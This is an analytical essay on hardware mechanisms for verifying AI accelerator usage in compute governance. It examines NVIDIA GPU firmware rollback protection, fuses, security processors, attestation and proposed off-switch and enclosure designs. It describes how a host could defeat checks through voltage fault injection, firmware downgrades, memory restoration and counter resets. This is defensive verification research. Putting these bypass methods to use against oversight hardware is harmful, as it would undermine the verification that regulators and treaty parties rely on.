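Fault injection can defeat a check without breaking any cryptography. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common form in which an attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. The same method might get an old firmware release past a version check.

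The clearest claim of rollback protection is in NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card. According to the brief, as quoted by Petrie, a separate security chip called the CEC checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start from it, and provides code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation.

The CEC's job varies by card. When NVIDIA ran short of these chips, it offered six Ampere cards, including the A100 80GB, in versions without one. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* explains that these versions still refuse old firmware, because the GPU has its own root of trust, but they lose key revocation and the ability to attest to the firmware they are running. The part number shows whether a card has a CEC, so inspectors should check it before they plan a shipment of older cards.

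### The version fuses in the Linux driver

Ampere-class GPUs keep firmware versions in fuses, which an open-source Linux driver reads using code by Alexandre Courbot. The code covers three of the GPU's internal processors, SEC2, NVDEC and GSP. Each has 16 version registers, numbered to match the pieces of firmware it can run. The driver reads a 32-bit register and takes the position of the highest bit set to 1 as the version, so the binary values 0111 and 0100 both give version 3.

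The code does not show that every bit has a fuse behind it, and a 32-bit register can have only a few. NVIDIA needs the fuses that do exist for firmware versions. If every bit had a fuse, each register would allow up to 32 increases, and the 48 registers would hold 1,536 bits, more than the tens or hundreds of spare bits that Petrie guessed.

The fuses probably work with the signatures on the firmware. The Linux kernel documentation page *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* shows that one of the start-up programs on these GPUs comes with several signatures and a field for their versions. The driver may read the fuses to pick the signature the GPU will accept. If so, raising the fuse value would leave an old release with no acceptable signature, which has the same effect as comparing its version number with a stored minimum. This link is an inference from names in the code and the firmware's layout.

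A verifier could not rely on the driver's reading, because the driver runs on the host's computer.

### The security processor on Hopper and Blackwell

Hopper and the next generation, Blackwell, start up differently. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a dedicated security processor inside the GPU, the FSP, which begins the process:

1. The FSP starts from permanent code as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host's processor.
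2. The driver tells the FSP where to find the next piece of firmware and supplies a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts that firmware.
4. The new firmware checks and loads the program that manages the GPU.

This account describes the signature check but doesn't mention a version check or a counter. It was written to help people understand the driver's code, so the omission is only weak evidence that the FSP lacks them.

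The FSP would be a good place to count power-ups, because the GPU cannot start without running the FSP's permanent code. But NVIDIA cannot change that code in GPUs it has already sold, so a count that no firmware version can skip would probably require a new generation of GPUs.

### What "not supported" means

NVIDIA sells Hopper GPUs on multi-GPU server boards called HGX. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* notes that rollback to firmware version 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported" for customers who use the company's Secure AI features with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later.

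This could mean that the hardware refuses the older release, or only that NVIDIA has not tested the combination and will not help customers who try it. The difference would matter to a host who wanted to hide a run. A laboratory could find out which is true by trying the downgrade on a spare board.

A server also contains many separate pieces of firmware. NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1*, release notes for its DGX H100 and H200 servers, lists separate version numbers for the GPUs' start-up firmware, the switches that connect them and an external root of trust. That root of trust probably does the same job as the CEC. It guards the other components but runs versioned firmware too, so a verifier would need to know what prevents someone from downgrading it.

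Downgrading firmware takes too little work to deter a host, so only a chip that refuses the old firmware prevents it. According to the notes, updating a tray of eight GPUs takes about 12.5 minutes. The 1,000 accelerators in the convoy would fill 125 trays, so updating them one after another would take about 26 hours. If a downgrade takes as long as an update, the host could load old firmware and later restore the current version in a little over two days in total, or faster by working on several trays at once.

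### Rewritable memory and the InfoROM

A usage record that changes every hour needs memory that the chip can rewrite but the host cannot restore to an earlier state. People interested in chip security have had to guess whether AI accelerators have such memory. In an online discussion about off-switches, one participant supposed that accelerators normally have no rewritable persistent memory. Another expected them to have some that is difficult to modify, because similar chips do, but was unsure whether it would be on the same piece of silicon.

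The InfoROM in NVIDIA's GPUs is rewritable memory that survives a loss of power. It stores a count of the seconds the driver has been loaded and, according to Linux kernel documentation, the values of settings such as error correction and confidential computing mode. Software can change these settings through the FSP without a firmware update, and the GPU applies the stored values the next time it starts.

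The FSP may therefore control the normal route for changing these settings. This does not show whether someone could restore the whole memory by another route, such as its connections on the board.

Petrie argued that the H100 must also have some protected memory, because rollback protection needs somewhere safe to store the minimum version number. His reasoning is sound, but he could not tell how much space was left for recording used licences. It is also unclear whether the firmware that counts use could write to that memory.

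If the H100 NVL's protected memory is in the CEC, which is a separate chip, the GPU would have to send its count there over wires on the board. That connection would need protection similar to that of the connection between Apple's Secure Enclave and its storage component.

O'Gara and colleagues think the ordinary configuration storage in modern chips nearly meets the requirements for secure memory. They say secure memory must allow more frequent rewriting and have stricter security, and a usage record needs both. A minimum version number might change ten times in a GPU's life, whereas an hourly count would change more than 40,000 times in five years of continuous use.

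### What the signed report contains

In confidential computing mode, an H100 produces a signed attestation report with measurements of its state. The customer's software checks the report before sending any data to the GPU.

This system would be poorly suited to checking a usage count. The checking software compares the GPU's firmware measurements with reference values from NVIDIA, but no reference value could show how many hours a particular GPU should have run.

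A verifier should assume that the report has no such field until NVIDIA documents one. It should assume the same about the minimum version number, since Petrie did not know whether the report included it. The driver-loaded counter is not a substitute, because NVIDIA documents it as a value that the management library returns to the host's own software.

The table separates what NVIDIA's documents and the Linux sources establish from what follows only by inference.

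| What the verifier needs | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of old firmware | Rollback protection on the H100 NVL and six Ampere cards | Ampere GPUs enforce the versions in their fuses | Whether the minimum on a particular board is high enough |
| Permanent code that runs at every start | The FSP on Hopper and Blackwell | A new design could count power-ups there | Whether the FSP already counts anything |
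| Memory the host cannot restore | No description of its size or location | Some exists for the minimum version number | Free space, and which firmware can write to it |
| A count of use | Seconds with the driver loaded | The count is in memory outside the GPU chip | Whether anything detects a restored copy |
| A signed statement of the count | Signed measurements on the H100 | A new field could carry the count | Whether any existing field does |

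### Proposals for enclosures and batteries

Governance researchers have proposed several ways to supply the missing parts. Petrie's 2024 licensing scheme would supply them with firmware alone. The chip accepts a licence only if the licence's number is higher than that of any it has used before, so it has to protect one number rather than a long list of used licences. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six.

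He gave high importance to rollback protection and protected memory, and medium importance to attestation. Attestation would matter more for a usage record, because a verifier can't trust a count unless the chip can sign it, whereas a chip can enforce a licence without reporting to anyone.

Petrie and Aarne proposed new hardware called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A "guarantee processor" would monitor an accelerator's use and check it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the equipment from tampering. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it, a form of joint signing.

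Their design goals include confidential storage of data, which would not by itself stop the host from restoring an earlier state. The enclosure would give more protection, since the host would have to get past it to reach the memory inside. Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that shows signs of tampering sufficient for checking past use. An enclosure that disables the accelerator when someone breaks in would be needed only for promises about future use. An inspection at site B checks past use, so the simpler enclosure would be enough.

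Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with the defensive hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on them. Adding components to existing accelerators would be quicker, but an attacker may find it easier to separate those components from the accelerator. A host who did so could run the accelerators without the components recording their use.

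O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a battery inside the enclosure to keep its monitoring running during shipping. They propose this for tamper detection, but the battery would also help against state restoration, because a component that never lost power could keep the latest count in working memory and detect if the copy in flash was out of date. A running cloud program can detect that someone has restored its disk in much the same way.

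The host might remove the battery or wait for it to run down, so the chip would have to treat a complete loss of power as possible tampering. That could cause false alarms if a few of 1,000 batteries failed in transit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several layers of batteries, so that if someone removes the outer ones, the inner ones respond only after a delay, which leaves time for maintenance.

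### Off-switches that store no history

Petrie's 2025 design for embedded off-switches needs no protected memory because it stores no history. It would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential function. A block works only while it has an allowance, which starts at zero each time the chip powers on. Only a licence that an authoriser has signed for the block's latest nonce can raise the allowance.

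State restoration achieves nothing against this design, because the chip has no stored allowance or list of used licences to restore.

The chip would have no usage record either, but the authoriser's list of licences could serve as one. It would show the most each chip could have run, though not the actual amount. Withholding licences during the journey would reliably prevent a hidden run only if the inspectors saw the chips switched off at site A. Otherwise, the host could keep them powered and use up any remaining allowance.

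The design depends on the random number generator, because an old licence would work again if a host could make a block repeat a nonce. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and including some blocks that do not need any. Those blocks would use a counter stored in antifuses, which would need about 2,000 bits per block for five years of daily licences. Using this version for 10,000 blocks would take 20 million bits, so it makes more sense as a supplement. Petrie also warns that an attacker might disable the high-voltage supply needed to write to antifuses, which is how Xbox 360 owners kept their consoles from burning fuses.

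Another variant uses no cryptography, and its protection against replay weakens with use. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce specifies 50 of them that the licence must contain. After 100 monthly licences, someone who had saved them all might know half the secret bits. A new nonce would then specify about 25 bits they didn't know, leaving about 34 million possibilities. With a delay of one second per guess, trying them all would take roughly a year.

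Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors for each block, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about half a per cent of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* objects that this allowance is tight once designers add protection against voltage disturbances and against attackers who infer secrets from power use. It also notes that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single protective boundary around them. Petrie relies on redundancy to resist physical attack, since an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

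### How close are these mechanisms to use?

The same 2026 paper rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility, based on a review of published work. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that there is no clear way to build it. Where sources disagreed, the paper took the more cautious view. These ratings bear most directly on a usage record:

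| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Registry of individual chips | Near-term |
| Remote attestation based on existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that resists a determined state | Requires R&D |
| Counting calculations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
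| Approval of training runs by several parties' signatures | Speculative |

The cheapest way to count calculations would be to reuse the performance counters already on AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the H100 can count floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses. It rates this approach the weakest against an adversary, because manufacturers designed the counters for debugging and exposed them through firmware interfaces. O'Gara and colleagues add that users can reset the counters directly, so a host would not need to save an old copy of the count.

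The rating for on-chip counting may be too pessimistic for a shipment, because it applies to counting every calculation. Burning one eFuse at each start is much simpler, and rollback protection already relies on similar storage. A manufacturer would still have to change the start-up code. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and four more years before enough chips have them.

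The paper also cites a warning from the research organisation RAND that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### What a manufacturer would have to show

NVIDIA's rollback protection shows that the company can protect a number that seldom changes. To claim the same protection for a usage count, a manufacturer would have to explain where the chip stores the count, list every way to write to that memory, including those used for repair, and include the count in the signed attestation.

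An independent laboratory could then test the claim on a few sample boards:

1. Take a signed reading with a new nonce.
2. Save the contents of every rewritable memory on the board.
3. Run the accelerator for two days, switch it off and restore all the saved contents.
4. Take another signed reading with a different nonce.

If the second reading shows no more use than it would if the accelerator had stayed off, the record has failed, no matter how strong its signature is. A higher count would be encouraging but less conclusive, because the laboratory might have missed a memory that a better-equipped host could reach.

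NVIDIA's documents give a verifier good reason to expect that an H100 NVL will refuse old firmware if its minimum firmware version is high enough. They give no comparable reason to believe that a chip has not been used just because its usage count is unchanged. A verifier should not accept an unchanged count as proof until a manufacturer has shown that an attacker cannot replace the chip's usage record with an earlier copy.
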